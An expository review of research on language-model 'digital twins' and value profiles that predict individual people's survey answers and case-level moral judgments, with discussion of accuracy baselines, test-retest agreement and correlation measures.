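# Predicting individuals' case-level judgments from their stated values with language models

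## What is predicted, from what, and how accuracy is measured

Psychologists, survey researchers and computer scientists now use large language models to predict, from what a person has said about their values, how that person will judge a particular case. Suppose a researcher asks a woman, "How important is honesty to you?", and she answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researcher then describes a man whose business went bankrupt a month ago. When his dying mother, who would be devastated by the news, asks how the business is doing, he tells her it is thriving. The researcher asks the woman whether he acted acceptably. The model must predict whether she will answer yes or no, using her rating of 6 and whatever else she has said about herself.

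A stated value, like her 6, is something a person says in general terms about their values or principles in an interview, survey or questionnaire. A case-level judgment, like her yes or no, is a person's verdict on one described scenario. These verdicts include moral appraisals and choices, such as which treatment a patient should have or who should get a kidney.

A woman who rates honesty highly could judge the bedside lie either way without contradicting herself. In Schwartz's (2022) theory of basic values, people rank their values against one another, almost any attitude or action involves more than one value, and the trade-off among the competing values guides the outcome. The bedside lie sets honesty against kindness, and a rating of honesty alone does not show how much she values kindness. Even ratings of both, say 6 for honesty and 5 for kindness, would not show how much grief would,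 in her view, excuse a lie of a given size. Schwartz also holds that a value influences action when the context makes it relevant, and she may have been thinking of tax returns when she rated honesty. Two people with identical priorities can also read the story differently, if one of them assumes that the mother was really asking for comfort.

### What the model receives

A simulation is a language model that receives information about one real person and an instruction to answer as that person would. The information varies a great deal between studies:

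- Demographics. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave the model five facts about each participant: age, gender, race, party and political ideology.
- A self-description. The same participants wrote a short paragraph about themselves, as they might for a stranger.
- An interview transcript. Theirs came from two-hour conversations with an AI interviewer, which asked for each person's life story and their views on social issues.
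- Survey answers. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and more. A simulation that draws on such a long record of one person's answers is a digital twin.
- A value questionnaire, in which people rate standard statements and the researcher turns the ratings into a score for each value. The battery of Toubia and colleagues includes 24 items on agentic and communal values (roughly, getting ahead and getting along). A prompt in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) shows how scores can reach a model: it describes a profile of 60 moral values, each with an importance between 0 and 1, and asks whether the main actor in a dilemma behaved acceptably.
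- Example judgments, which are the person's earlier verdicts on other concrete cases.
- A value profile, a short text describing the person's values. The person can write it, or a model can infer it from example judgments, which is how Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, obtained theirs.

Only some of these inputs are stated values. Demographic data include no stated values, and interviews mix them with biography, so an accurate prediction from a transcript may depend as much on the person's life history as on their values.

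Park and colleagues tell the model that it is simulating a specific real survey respondent, paste in that person's material, add up to four questions with their answer options, and require the model to return one option word for word. If the material includes survey answers, they delete the ones the model has to predict. For personality questions, they delete every item about the trait being predicted. They do not first train the model on other participants' answers to the target questions. Some teams do, such as Sorensen and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small model on the ratings of half their participants and tested it on the other half.

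### Three prediction tasks

Studies of simulation differ in what they predict and what they predict it from, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about performance on another.

Much of the published evidence is about predicting people's abstract answers from their other abstract answers. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, asks whether sex before marriage is always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. In one set-up that Park and colleagues describe, the model predicts a person's reply using their reply to the same question about people in their early teens. This only requires information about how opinions cluster. The researchers suggest that surveys may do well at predicting attitudes because this is "like predicting like".

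Predicting verdicts on cases from abstract answers is the honesty problem, and it is harder for the reasons that Schwartz's theory gives. In one *Twin-2K-500* item, participants say whether they would accept a vaccine that carries a 5% chance of death to protect against a flu that kills 10% of those it affects. The digital twin has the participant's scores for empathy, anxiety, risk aversion and much else. Toubia and colleagues withhold the answers to this scenario and the survey's other classic decision experiments, so the twin's predictions have to be based on general traits.

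Earlier verdicts can also predict new ones. A model that sees how someone judged ten other white lies can extend the pattern without any account of what the person values. Sorensen and colleagues study this task with ratings of toxic comments, hate speech, moral situations and political opinions. Their inferred value profiles read like statements of values, but all the information in them comes from the person's verdicts, so their success shows that a model can compress verdicts into a paragraph. Testing whether people's own accounts of their values would work as well requires profiles that people supply themselves.

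### Raw accuracy and the modal baseline

Raw accuracy is the share of answers that the simulation gets right. An exact match is a harsh standard on a rating scale, so many studies give partial credit. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) divides the distance between the person's answer and the simulation's by the scale's range, then subtracts the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Under this scoring, even random answers earned 0.629 across the paper's outcomes. Park and colleagues required an exact match, and random guessing on their survey items got 35%. Accuracy scores based on partial credit therefore aren't directly comparable with those based on exact matching.

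Even with the scoring fixed, an accuracy percentage means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a naive guess and the best accuracy anyone could achieve. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* that 55% accuracy would be striking for predicting the direction of a stock price but dismal for predicting the movement of the Earth.

The modal baseline is the natural lower reference point here. It is the accuracy reached by predicting the most common answer for everyone. For rating scales, the equivalent is to predict an average. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) predict each person's answer with the mean answer of the other participants. Sorensen and colleagues get a similar reference point by training a model to predict how people in general answer the questions, without any information about the rater.

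One reasonable objection to majority-answer baselines is that they use other people's answers to the same question, which a simulation does not get. Ahn and colleagues note that one research team excluded these baselines for that reason. The objection matters for someone deciding whether to run a survey at all, but much less for testing whether a simulation has captured anything about the individual, because a baseline that treats everyone alike contains no information about what distinguishes one person from another. The advantage of using the sample's own answers can also be modest. The most common answer in Park and colleagues' sample was right 59.3% of the time over 150 questions, while the most common answer in a public survey from 2022 was right 56.3% of the time over the 132 questions the two had in common.

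### Test-retest agreement and the two normalised scores

People sometimes answer the same question differently when a researcher asks it again. Test-retest agreement is how often they give the same answer both times, usually some weeks apart. Dividing a simulation's accuracy by test-retest agreement gives its normalised accuracy. A value of 1 means that the simulation matches people's answers as often as they match their own. The 85% that Toubia and colleagues quote for interview-based simulations is a normalised accuracy.

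Normalised accuracy can suggest that a program predicts each participant almost perfectly, even when it has no information about any of them. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" to a question, and 88% of people give the same answer when asked again. A program that predicts "yes" for everyone is 80% accurate, so its normalised accuracy is 80/88, or 0.91.

Normalised gain removes the head start:

normalised gain = (accuracy − modal baseline) / (test-retest agreement − modal baseline)

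| Prediction for each person | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 80% | 0.91 | 0 |
| A simulation that spots some of the people who say no | 84% | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| The person's own answer on the other occasion | 88% | 1.00 | 1 |

All three rows have a normalised accuracy between 0.91 and 1.00, so they all look respectable and the differences between them look small. Normalised gain spreads the same differences over the range from 0 to 1. Studies of medical decisions often correct agreement for chance instead, which serves a related purpose.

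The problem also occurs in real data. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation of the *Twin-2K-500* digital twins, the twins were 89.0% as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own answers. Using the average of the other participants' answers as the prediction scored 92.6% on the same measure.

Normalised gain has a published precedent in the "completeness" measure of Fudenberg and colleagues, which divides a theory's improvement over a naive rule by the largest improvement possible with the same information. The formulas have the same form, but normalised gain uses accuracy instead of error, and test-retest agreement is only a stand-in for the best achievable prediction. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that completeness depends on which cases the researcher includes, and the same is true of normalised gain. If nearly everyone agrees on a set of dilemmas, there is little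 room to improve on the modal baseline, so small errors in the model's accuracy, the baseline or the test-retest agreement change the ratio a lot.

### Why test-retest agreement is not an upper limit

A simulation can predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do. Suppose someone says yes to a question with probability 0.9 each time she is asked, independently of her other answers. If she is asked twice, she says yes both times with probability 0.81 and no both times with probability 0.01, so she agrees with herself 82% of the time. A predictor that always says yes is right 90% of the time. Dividing 90% by 82% gives a normalised accuracy of about 1.10.

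A fixed prediction can match a person's answers more often than the person's own retest does, because both answers in a retest can vary and the prediction stays the same. For anyone who says yes with a probability *p* above one half, always predicting yes beats self-agreement by (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*). The advantage peaks at 12.5 percentage points, when *p* is 0.75. Correlations behave the same way. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the standard result that a questionnaire with a test-retest reliability of 0.40 can correlate with an error-free measure at up to √0.40, or about 0.63.

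So a simulation whose accuracy equals test-retest agreement may still have room to improve. The example also shows a weakness in normalised gain. If everybody answered as this woman does, the modal baseline would be 90% and test-retest agreement 82%, so the denominator would be negative and the ratio meaningless. The measure is useful only where people repeat their own answers clearly more often than they give the most common one.

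The time between the two occasions also affects measured reliability, because people sometimes change their minds. For that reason, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats human retest figures as a lower bound on reliability. Its two sources for these figures have intervals of ten days and two years. A longer interval raises a simulation's normalised accuracy because people repeat fewer of their answers. A simulation with 72% accuracy has a normalised accuracy of 0.90 if people repeat 80% of their answers, and 0.96 if they repeat only 75%. Over short intervals, memory can have the opposite effect, because people who recall their earlier answers may repeat them.

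### Telling one person from another

A simulation can match a group's answers overall without predicting what each person would say. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) imagine a set of synthetic answers with the same distribution as the human ones, then randomly reassign them among the participants. This removes the individual-level signal, the part of a prediction that distinguishes one person from another, but the averages stay the same. A small average error does not show that the predictions contained any such signal. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches that conclusion for personality questionnaires, where the models' predictions often stayed close to how people score in general.

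Correlation across people measures this signal directly. For one question, the researcher pairs each participant's answer with the prediction for that participant and checks whether people with higher predictions gave higher answers. A prediction that is the same for everyone gets no credit, however accurate it is. Researchers have to calculate the correlation separately for each question because, across many questions, predictions based only on knowing that most people condemn theft and few condemn white lies will correlate well with almost anybody's answers. Peng and colleagues found much lower correlations than Park and colleagues did with interviews, but warn that the two sets of figures aren't comparable, because Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions.

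Correlation ignores the overall level of the answers, so it can improve when accuracy does not. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model given the full record predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, so they are equally accurate, but the second puts the two people in the right order. This improvement would help someone who wants to know which patients are more likely to refuse a treatment, but not someone who needs a particular patient's actual answer.

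Ahn and colleagues split a person's answer into the average answer to the item and the person's deviation from it. They then split the deviation into noise and a signal that persists when the person answers again. They also divide this signal, as case-level judgments require, into a general component and a question-specific one. The general component is a person's tendency to judge nearly everything more or less harshly than others do. The question-specific component is how the person departs from that tendency on a particular question, as when someone who is usually strict about lies forgives one told at a sick person's bedside. A general description of a person can help predict the question-specific component only if it includes something relevant to that question.

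## Digital twins built from 500 survey answers

In January 2025, Toubia and colleagues began the four rounds of surveys that became the Twin-2K-500 dataset. Of the 2,509 Americans who finished the first round, 2,058 completed all four, spending an average of almost two and a half hours in total.

Most of the questions are about the person in general. Personality scales make up 279 of them, tests of reasoning and knowledge 85, economic preferences 34 and demographics 14. Fewer than a tenth of the questions measure stated values. These are the 24 items on agentic and communal values, 16 on individualism and collectivism, and six on "green" consumer values.

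The twins had to predict answers to the remaining 88 questions, which come from classic experiments on judgment and from a study of whether people would buy a product at a given price. The researchers asked these questions again two to four weeks later, showing each participant the same version both times. With partial credit for near misses, the twins scored 71.7%, participants repeating their own answers scored 81.7%, and random answers scored 59.2%. Dividing the twins' score by the participants' score gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%.

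Ahn and colleagues used a harder baseline than random answers, the average answer of the other participants. The twins' normalised gain over that baseline was about −0.5, so a researcher would have done better to use the average and ignore the individual records. Changing the model or the prompt made little difference. Toubia and colleagues tried a larger model, step-by-step reasoning, a summary in place of the full record, and fine-tuning, and every variant scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

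The overall score also doesn't show the twins' large errors on the questions that most resemble case-level judgments. About 45% of participants refused the risky flu vaccine, which carries half the flu's chance of death, but only 4% of the twins did. So at least 41% of participants refused a vaccine that their twin accepted. The twins therefore correctly predicted whether a person would accept or refuse for at most 59% of participants, while predicting "accept" for everyone would have been correct for 55%.

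Another experiment asked whether a physician had been right to operate. People judged the decision more favourably when the operation succeeded than when it failed, while the twins all approved of it and their judgments did not differ significantly between the two outcomes. On immigration, about 45% of participants supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. Toubia and colleagues suggest that the twins may express more trust in the medical profession than people do, and that the underlying models may reflect conservative views poorly on polarised topics.

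### The same people, 164 new outcomes

Another drawback of testing on classic experiments is that a model may have read about them and their results during training. Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues invited the same participants back for 19 new pre-registered studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news story to the perceived fairness of a hotel fee. Each twin now had the participant's full record, including answers to the earlier experiments, and received the same new questions as the participant.

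| What the predictions draw on | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record of 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all the accuracy comes from the language model's general knowledge of how people answer. A model with no information about the participant scores 0.734, and giving it the participant's full record raises the score by 0.014. The difference in accuracy between using the full record and using 14 demographic facts isn't statistically significant.

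Peng and colleagues calculated the correlations across participants for one outcome at a time, so they show whether the extra answers helped to tell people apart. The correlation is above zero even with the question alone because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question. The full record did help, and its correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but it was small. Squaring 0.197 gives about 0.04, so for a typical outcome the twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the variation between people.

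Correlation can improve much more than accuracy. For participants' ratings of their lack of control, replacing demographics with the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

These results came from GPT-4.1. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original survey did not significantly outperform it. The highest correlation Peng and colleagues found in any configuration was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness of its answers set to the minimum.

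They group the twins' errors into five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to represent.
- Stereotyping. The twins' answers stayed close to what the same model predicted from demographics alone.
- Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
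- Ideological bias. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people, and more acceptance of technology, than the participants' did.
- Hyper-rationality. The twins knew too much and reasoned too well. They picked the correct definition of a consumer fee 99.9% of the time, compared with 51.8% for people.

### Fees, advertisements and political donors

Several of the 19 studies asked for something close to a verdict on a described practice. In one, 400 participants each rated the fairness of six out of 19 fees, such as a hotel's resort fee or a landlord's move-in charge, on a scale from 1 to 7. The twins' average rating nearly matched the participants', at 3.27 compared with 3.28.

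The twins were less accurate on individual fees than on the overall average, where errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. People found a rental company's daily charge for a toll transponder slightly fair (4.15), while the twins' average was 3.27. People objected strongly to a fee for delivering tickets (2.56), but the twins' average was much higher (3.61). The twins' ratings also varied only half as much between individuals as the participants' did. On government regulation of such fees, the twins exaggerated the effect of politics, giving liberal participants stronger pro-regulation views than they expressed.

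The difference between group and individual results is clearest in the privacy study, where participants judged how far different kinds of online advertising violated their privacy. The twins ranked the practices in much the same order as people did, but rated them as less of a violation overall. Across individuals, Peng and colleagues found almost no correlation between a participant's scores and the twin's, so an advertiser could not have used the twins to identify which people object.

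A related study compared advertisements aimed at particular demographic groups with ones aimed at a broad audience. Like people, the twins rated demographic targeting as less fair, and their average ratings were similar to people's. They matched people less closely on decisions by algorithms, and were less averse than people to employers using algorithms in hiring.

In another study, participants judged people who donate to both political parties. They thought less of these donors, especially if the motive seemed to be self-interest, such as gaining access to politicians. The twins judged the donors less harshly, and sometimes even favourably. This is a large error for predicting moral verdicts, because the disapproval was common among participants.

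To predict a person's verdicts on cases, a twin must also react to details as strongly as the person does. Peng and colleagues had 1,001 participants imagine working on a team project, and told a randomly chosen group that a teammate had missed a tight deadline. Participants then rated their trust in the team and their confidence in managing conflict. The missed deadline shifted people's answers by 0.44 points on a 7-point scale and the twins' by 0.10, which may be due to chance. In a second scenario, participants imagined solving a puzzle. Making it difficult and adding time pressure and onlookers shifted people's answers by 1.21 points and the twins' by 0.62. A twin that underreacts will tend to give similar answers to cases that the person would treat differently.

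It is unclear whether moral verdicts are generally harder to predict than other answers. Across the 164 outcomes, correlations were lower for positive or negative evaluations, political topics and questions with a socially desirable answer. They were higher for questions about conflict and "social cognition", which includes judging other people's behaviour. Disapproval of a two-party donor has features of both groups.

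### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Wang and colleagues reanalyzed 12 experiments from the original dataset in which different participants saw different versions of a question. They took each person's answer and subtracted the average answer to the version that person saw. They did the same for the twins, then correlated the differences. This removes any accuracy a twin gains merely by predicting how a version affects people in general.

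One experiment describes the same choice to some participants in terms of gains and to others in terms of losses. The loss wording increased people's willingness to take the risky option by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' by 0.94, so the twins would pass an ordinary test of whether a simulation reproduces a known finding. But after removing the effect of the wording, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003.

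If the twins' answers were shuffled among the participants who saw the same version, as in Wang and colleagues' thought experiment, the average effect would still be 0.94. Almost no information about individuals would be lost, because the answers contained almost none.

The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028, and the correlation for the judgment of the physician's decision to operate was 0.025. Only two experiments exceeded 0.10. One, about whether a country should ban a particular foreign car, reached 0.170. The other reached 0.260 even though the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. Success at predicting average effects is therefore poor evidence of success at predicting individuals' answers, and vice versa. Some of these low correlations may partly reflect unstable human answers, since nothing can correlate strongly with answers people give almost at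 random.

Wang and colleagues also use the correlations to estimate how many participants a researcher could do without. When predictions supplement a human sample, they can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most about the square of the correlation. For the best experiment this is 6.7%, so the researcher would still need about 93% of the planned participants. The team then supposed that each study had fallen 10% short of its intended sample and repeated the calculation 500 times per experiment, but the twins never made up the shortfall.

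Personality scores have no obvious connection with many of these experiments, so the team tried a topic on which personal information should be more useful. An earlier study had asked 1,056 Democrats and Republicans how warmly they felt towards each party, how civilised they considered its members, and how they thought the other side would answer. Newer GPT, Llama and Qwen models all estimated the average gaps between the parties better than their predecessors. Their correlations with individual answers were less consistent:

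| Model family | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.190 | 0.222 |
| Llama | 0.017 | 0.111 |
| Qwen | 0.195 | 0.187 |

Richer inputs brought no reliable improvement either. Wang and colleagues gave the models a person's party alone, a profile of nine basic facts, or a summary of the person's longer survey record, and which input worked best depended on the model. They could compare only group averages, because the people with long records had never answered the party questions. Their result is therefore compatible with the mega-study, where the full record slightly improved the correlation with individuals.

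### Other models and other surveys

The individual-level signal was also weak when Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, reran the original tasks with six other models. Accuracies were between 67.8% and 72.0%, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The vaccine error also recurred, with between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refusing the vaccine in the five models for which the paper gives a figure.

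A separate dataset that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic showed a similar pattern. Accuracy was mostly between 0.75 and 0.80. Correlations across people were consistently lower than correlations within one person's answers, which a model can raise by knowing what most people think. Telling the models the survey date and what was in the news made little difference.

Zhang and Ma also checked whether the twins' answers measure the same thing as people's. In a personality questionnaire, some items are more closely tied to a trait than others. If a twin's answers reflect openness in the way a person's do, the same items should be closely tied to openness in both. On one questionnaire, the strength of this tie differed significantly between twins and people for more than half of the items, and no model fully reproduced the human pattern. A twin can therefore get the same openness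 score as the person from a different pattern of answers, which is a reason to be cautious about using twins' trait scores in place of people's.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 people from the Socio-Economic Panel, a German household survey that has run since 1984 and was not designed for building twins. Each twin used up to 766 of a person's answers to predict 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590, from two different models. That correlation is about three times the average in the mega-study.

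The long record also improved predictions beyond what demographics achieved here. One of the models scored about 65% with no personal information, 70.6% with demographics and 76.2% with everything, while its correlation rose from 0.265 with demographics to 0.504 with everything. The gains were largest on the hardest third of the questions, where a generic guess tends to fail. Accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on those questions and by 2.2 on the easiest third.

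Kinzinger and Hartmann found that, with all the answers available, every model was more accurate when the answers were listed in their original form than when they were summarized in prose, by up to 9.8 percentage points. One participant had picked the lowest of six levels for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. This was summarized as "She does not react annoyed", which loses how strongly she rejected the statement. However, Peng and colleagues tested much shorter records that kept numerical scores and percentile ranks, and these worked about as well as the full ones.

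### Are twins better on questions close to their input?

A defender of digital twins could argue that the mega-study was an unfair test. Most of its questions were only distantly related to the original survey, and twins should do better when a person's survey answers include something closely related to the new question.

Much of the evidence fits this argument. Kinzinger and Hartmann split a single survey at random, so when a housing question was withheld, the twin's input would usually include other housing questions. In the mega-study, the high correlation for feeling a lack of control makes sense because the record includes long scales for anxiety and depression. Zhang and Ma tested relevance more directly by predicting people's answers to personality questions from different parts of their records. The answers most relevant to personality predicted them nearly as well as the whole record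 did, and demographics did worse.

Kinzinger and Hartmann explain their high correlation differently. They think each question in the German panel carries more information about how people differ than the personality and cognitive tests in Twin-2K-500 do. Both explanations could be true, and their experiment can't distinguish between them. They found no difference between choosing input questions at random and choosing those on which people differ most, but they did not try choosing inputs by their relevance to the question being predicted.

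Twins can predict a judgment poorly even when it comes from the same survey as their input. People judged the physician in that survey, within weeks of answering the other questions, but their judgments correlated with the twins' predictions at only 0.025. Apparently little in the twins' input showed who would blame a doctor for a bad outcome.

For the questions about political parties, Wang and colleagues calculated correlations among people of the same party, which removes the differences that affiliation would explain. The best average correlation, only 0.222, therefore shows how well the models distinguished between members of the same party. It is weak evidence about the value of a closely related input such as party affiliation, so it counts little against the defender.

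The argument is largely right, but it gives little reason to expect success at predicting case-level judgments. Attitudes, values and personality accounted for only 3.8% of the withheld German questions, or about seven of them. The rest covered subjects such as work, migration, housing and income, where one fact about a person often narrows down another. For example, a retired person is unlikely to report a long commute. How someone rates kindness or independence does not narrow down their opinion of a resort fee to a comparable degree.

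A better language model would not necessarily solve this, because the record may contain too little relevant information. Peng and colleagues tested that possibility with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method for tabular data. They gave it the same long records as the twins, but also trained it on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, which the twins did not have. Even with 650 participants in the training data, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins matched XGBoost trained on about 180 participants. More training data might have raised the figure, so 0.29 is not a strict limit on what can be predicted from the records, but it is about half the best correlation in the German study.

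## Value statements, value profiles and past ratings compared as evidence

The Twin-2K-500 twins were based on a mix of personality scales, reasoning tests and a few value questions, so their weak results don't show which kind of information about a person is most useful. Two studies test this more directly by keeping the people and questions the same and changing what the model receives. The first compares value statements with demographics, and the second compares past ratings, value profiles and demographics.

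### Predicting survey answers from value statements

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) turned the World Values Survey into a prediction test called IndieValueCatalog. It contains the answers of about 93,000 people in more than 70 countries to 253 questions. The researchers rewrote each answer as a first-person statement, such as "I feel very secure these days." In the main version, they merged answers on the same side of a question, such as "agree strongly" and "agree", which left most questions with only two options.

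The researchers set aside 800 people for testing. For each person, a model received up to 200 statements and predicted the person's answers to 39 other questions, three on each of 13 topics. They repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions and averaged the results.

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
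| GPT-4o, demographic statements only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 value statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 value statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| A vote among the 24 most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on other people's answers, 200 value statements | 74.7% |

Giving GPT-4o two hundred statements raised its accuracy by almost nine points, but it still did slightly worse than a baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the other models, also fell just short of that baseline, at 64.7%. All these models are from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones.

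The statements contained more information than GPT-4o extracted. The vote in the table uses no language model. It takes the most common answer among the 24 respondents who share the most statements with the test person. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, went from 54.3% to 74.7% after training on other people's answers. Both methods could learn how answers to the target questions relate to other answers, which GPT-4o had to infer. Such training doesn't always help this much, as the XGBoost results in Peng and colleagues' mega-study showed.

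The statements may partly indicate a person's country. In a worldwide survey, people who share many answers probably often live in the same place, which would make the vote more accurate. But country can't explain all of the statements' predictive power. Jiang and colleagues trained one model to predict from demographic statements, which include country, religion and income, and another to predict from value statements, using the same number of training examples. The demographic model reached 67.4% and the value model 73.5%.

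GPT-4o did much worse when the answer options kept their original strength, so that it had to distinguish "very secure" from "quite secure", for example. It scored 33.1% with no information, only 35.6% with 200 value statements, and 40.7% with demographics alone. Always choosing the most common answer was right 48.7% of the time. Some of the remaining error could come from people who would answer differently on another day, but the study reports no retest figures.

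### Where the statements helped

The average gain hides large differences between topics. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on eight of the 13.

| Topic | No information | 200 statements | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 37.2% | 72.8% | +35.6 |
| Migration | 32.4% | 52.7% | +20.3 |
| Social capital and trust | 53.9% | 71.8% | +17.9 |
| Ethical values and norms | 65.5% | 77.8% | +12.3 |
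| Science and technology | 67.1% | 67.7% | +0.6 |
| Economic values | 58.3% | 58.0% | −0.3 |
| Happiness and well-being | 79.7% | 78.6% | −1.1 |
| Postmaterialist priorities | 34.7% | 30.0% | −4.7 |

High accuracy on a topic therefore doesn't show that the statements were useful. GPT-4o was most accurate on questions about happiness, but it was just as accurate on them without any information about the person. The statements improved accuracy by 12 points on questions about ethical norms, such as whether it is justifiable to claim government benefits to which one is not entitled.

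The postmaterialist questions ask people to choose among goals for their country, such as keeping order or giving citizens more say. Each question has four options, which makes a correct guess less likely and partly explains the low score, but not why 200 statements didn't improve it. A plausible reason is that most people favour all four goals, and a list of what someone favours doesn't show which goal they would put first. In Schwartz's theory, case-level judgments are difficult for the same reason, because they involve trade-offs between values that a person holds at once.

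A few relevant statements could predict answers about as well as the full set. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o statements on one topic at a time, nine about religion predicted other religious answers with 75.9% accuracy, and 20 about ethics predicted other ethical answers with 78.9%. Both figures are slightly above those for 200 mixed statements. Religious statements also predicted ethical answers well (74.1%), but 32 statements about political participation did not improve those predictions (61.4%). This supports the argument that twins predict more accurately when the record includes something closely related to the question.

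The main limitation of IndieValueCatalog as evidence about case-level judgments is that it uses survey answers to predict other survey answers. The "novel cases" that Jiang and colleagues describe are more questions from the same survey. The question about benefits, for example, doesn't describe a claimant or their circumstances. A person could call such claims unjustifiable and still excuse a mother who hides a week's wages to pay for her child's medicine. The researchers acknowledge that static, abstract questions lack the complexity of real interactions.

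### How a value profile is made and tested

Sorensen and colleagues worked with verdicts on particular items, such as whether a comment is hateful. Their method has two parts, an encoder that writes a value profile and a decoder that uses it to predict new ratings:

1. The researchers randomly divide each rater's ratings into two sets, with at least two ratings in each.
2. The encoder, a language model, receives the first set. Its prompt asks for a bulleted list of values or beliefs the rater may have, general enough to apply elsewhere. The prompt allows speculation as long as the list is exhaustive.
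3. The decoder, a smaller language model, receives the profile and an item from the second set. It gives a probability for each possible rating.
4. The researchers train only the decoder, using half of the raters. They don't train the encoder, partly to keep its profiles readable.

They also train separate decoders that receive the rater's demographics, the rater's past ratings, or, as a baseline, no information about the rater.

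Sorensen and colleagues compare the decoders by measuring how much a description of the rater reduces the decoder's prediction loss. The loss for one rating is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the decoder gave to the rating the person chose. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The usable information in a description, measured in nats, is the average loss without the description minus the average loss with it.

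Suppose a rater calls two comments toxic. Without information about her, the decoder gives "toxic" a probability of 0.7 both times, for a loss of 0.357 each. With her profile, the probability rises to 0.8 for the first comment (a loss of 0.223) and falls to 0.65 for the second (0.431). The average loss falls to 0.327, so the profile provides 0.030 nats of information. Accuracy would not improve, because "toxic" was the decoder's best guess every time.

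### Ratings, profiles and demographics on six datasets

The table gives accuracy, with usable information in brackets. The profiles come from the strongest encoder, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The decoder given past ratings received up to 32 of them for political opinions in the US, hate speech and ValuePrism, up to 16 for toxicity, and up to eight for the last two datasets.

| What is judged | No information | Demographics | Inferred profile | Past ratings |
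|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, US | 52.0% | 61.0% (0.128) | 60.3% (0.117) | 62.3% (0.158) |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% (0.003) | 74.8% (0.060) | 76.3% (0.079) |
| Toxicity of conversations | 71.8% | 71.6% (0.002) | 75.7% (0.074) | 77.0% (0.105) |
| Moral situations (ValuePrism) | 59.2% | none available | 77.3% (0.286) | 77.9% (0.305) |
| Political opinions, UK | 24.8% | 25.3% (0.016) | 25.8% (0.022) | 27.9% (0.042) |
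| Choice between chatbot answers | 56.6% | 58.6% (0.005) | 60.4% (0.020) | 58.0% (0.009) |

The last two datasets have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, and Sorensen and colleagues base their conclusions mainly on the other four. In all four, past ratings were the best evidence. Value profiles came second except on US political opinions, where demographics did slightly better.

For hate speech and toxicity, even the best evidence, a rater's judgments of 16 or 32 similar items, raised accuracy by only five or six points over knowing nothing about the rater. There are no retest figures here either, so it is unclear how much more accurate the predictions could have been.

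On the four large datasets, the profiles kept between 71% and 94% of the usable information in the past ratings. These figures probably make the profiles look slightly better than they are. According to the paper's technical notes, the encoder used all of a rater's ratings from the first set, while the decoder received at most 32. In the toxicity data the average rater judged about 400 conversations, so a profile could summarise far more ratings than the decoder received directly. For US opinions, hate speech and toxicity, a profile was as useful as between four and eight raw ratings.

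The quality of the profile also depends on the model that writes it. On toxicity, predictions from profiles written by two smaller models were worse than predictions made with no information.

The demographic exception is weaker than it looks, because the "demographics" for US political opinions include party, ideology and religion, which are closer to stated values than to facts like age. A decoder given only the answers that Sorensen and colleagues class as values gained 0.106 nats from them, compared with 0.015 from the identity answers. Ideology alone provided 0.091. So a single general statement about someone's politics is strong evidence of their political opinions.

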